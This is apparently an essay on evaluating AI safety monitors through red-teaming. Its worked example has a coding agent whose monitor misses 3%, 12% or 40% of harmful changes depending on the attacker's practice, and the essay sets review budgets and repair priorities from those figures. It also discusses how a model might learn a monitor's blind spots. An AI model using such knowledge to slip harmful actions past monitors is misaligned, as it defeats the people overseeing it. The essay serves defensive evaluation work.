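Reports should specify exactly what was withheld and from whom. CAISI withheld tasks from the attacker. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic had professional red-teamers attack Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments kept out of its training. For Opus 5, Anthropic says that its alignment tests, except where marked, avoid the tools, prompts and detailed scenarios used in training. Anthropic's precautions make it less likely that a model does well because it was trained on similar tests, but they don't limit the attacker's practice.

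A single-attempt result estimates the risk from an attacker that has never practised and gets one try. It puts no upper limit on the risk from an attacker that has learned something in training or can try again. Producing this estimate takes little searching for attacks but many fresh tasks. If a monitor misses 3 of 100 harmful actions, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, and narrowing this to about one percentage point either way takes around 1,100 tasks. Each attempt also needs an attacker with no experience of the monitor. A developer can start a new instance of an AI attacker for each task, but each human tester can supply only one such attempt.

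These results mean little without the false alarm rate at the same setting, because a monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve showing how both error rates change as the defence becomes stricter. CAISI also notes that averages can hide severity. Its 57% average combined attacks ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, and their success rates were very different.

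### Miss rates of 3%, 12% and 40%

Suppose a company wants a coding agent to make 2,000 changes a month to a payment system. Its red team attacks the monitor after three different amounts of practice, receiving a verdict after each trial. The company then measures each chosen attack on fresh tasks so that lucky trials don't distort the results. The monitor misses 3% of harmful changes from an attacker with no practice, 12% after ten trials and 40% after 1,000.

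People will review a random share *r* of the changes that the monitor doesn't flag. They recognise a harmful change 90% of the time, whatever made the monitor miss it, and each review takes 15 minutes. The company will accept the agent if at most 2% of harmful changes would escape both checks:

miss rate × (1 − 0.9*r*) ≤ 2%.

Almost all changes are harmless and unflagged, so the review hours are close to *r* × 500 a month.

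| Practice before the attempt that counts | Miss rate | Share of changes to review | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 37% | 185 |
| 10 trials | 12% | 93% | 463 |
| 1,000 trials | 40% | Even 100% is not enough | 500, with 4% still escaping |

The 40% matters most for the decision to deploy. If the company can't rule out that the model has had the equivalent of 1,000 trials, no amount of this kind of review will meet its target, and it should repair the monitor or give the agent less access. The company couldn't easily rule this out if a grader had used the monitor's verdicts throughout training. It would have a better case for ruling it out if the verdicts had stayed out of training, later review gave the model no feedback, and the first flag ended a run.

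The company can then decide how much review to buy. If it has good evidence that the model has had no useful practice, it can use the 3% miss rate and budget for 185 hours. If it thinks the model may have learned as much as an attacker does in about ten trials, perhaps from published descriptions or related training, it should pay for 463 hours. If the model's practice could be worth anywhere from ten to 1,000 trials, the miss rate could be anywhere from 12% to 40%, so the company needs another measurement, for example at 100 trials. The measured rates are also uncertain. If the 3% came from only 100 tasks, the true rate could be as high as 8.5%, which would require people to review 85% of the changes.

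To decide what to repair first, the company needs to know which weakness each search found. Suppose the ten-trial searches usually find weakness A, while only the longest search finds weakness B. Repairing A would lower the ten-trial miss rate by 9 points, from 12% to 3%, and repairing B would lower the 1,000-trial rate by 28 points, from 40% to 12%. If the repairs cost the same and a miss would do equal harm in either case, the company should repair B first only if the probability that the model has had 1,000 trials of practice is more than about a third (9/28) of the probability that it has had ten. A company that looked only at the worst result would always repair B first.

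### Too generous or too strict

A test can overestimate or underestimate the attacker. If the company pays for 463 hours of review a month when the model has had no practice, it wastes 278 of them. If it relies on the 40% figure, it may decide not to deploy a useful agent at all.

A test that is too generous to the attacker also makes defences that depend on the attacker's ignorance, like monitor Y in the earlier comparison, look worse than they are. If *p* is the chance that the attacker has practised, monitor X misses 8 + 2*p* per cent of harmful actions on average and Y misses 2 + 28*p*, so Y is better unless *p* is above 23%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison of image classifiers, in which a hardened classifier made more errors on ordinary images than an unprotected one. The hardened classifier was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.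 Goodfellow comments that it is usually unrealistic to assume that an attacker is always present or never present.

If the test restricts the red team's practice too much, the company gets false confidence. Suppose it plans for 3% and buys 185 hours of review, but the model has had the equivalent of ten trials of practice. Then 8% of harmful changes will escape both checks, four times the company's limit. After the equivalent of 1,000 trials, 27% will escape.

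Which error is worse depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. At $60 an hour, the extra 278 hours of review cost about $16,700 a month, and with a practised attacker they cut the share of harmful changes that escape by 6 percentage points. If such an attacker made one attempt a month, the extra review would be worth its cost if a successful attempt did more than about $278,000 of damage. With one attempt in ten years, the damage would have to exceed about $33 million. A generous test is therefore easiest to justify for actions that could cause very large or irreversible losses. For minor actions that people can undo, the money may be better spent elsewhere.

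The company is also likely to notice too much review sooner than too little, because it pays for unnecessary review every month, while a harmful change that escapes both checks may never be discovered. Managers who respond only to what they can see will tend to cut review too far. They are less likely to do this by accident if the company sets the budgets and the acceptable risk before the results arrive.

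### Repairing flaws a model might never find

After 1,000 trials, a red team may find a flaw that a deployed model would be very unlikely to find. Although Gilmer and colleagues object to unrealistic attackers, they conclude that errors found by adversaries "are still just errors" and worth removing if possible. A careless or overeager agent can run into a monitor's blind spot without trying to evade the monitor.

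Such accidents become more likely as the number of actions grows. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but agents that took a billion actions a month would encounter it about once a month. A red team that deliberately searches for such failures can find some that random testing would almost certainly miss, and it would be wasteful to ignore them just because the search was artificial.

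The estimate that a model won't find the flaw may also be wrong, or become wrong. A later model may be better at predicting what a monitor overlooks, or may have read an account of the flaw. Fixing the flaw protects against all of these possibilities, so the company doesn't have to work out which is likely.

Some repairs do more harm than good. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed made more errors on ordinary inputs than an undefended system did. If fixing weakness B raised the monitor's false alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point, agents that took a million harmless actions a day would face 1,000 more interruptions. It might be better to withdraw the agent's permission for the action concerned, or to require a person's approval for it. If the company does change the monitor, it should repeat both the short and the long searches, because a change that stops the red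 team's attack may leave the underlying weakness in place.
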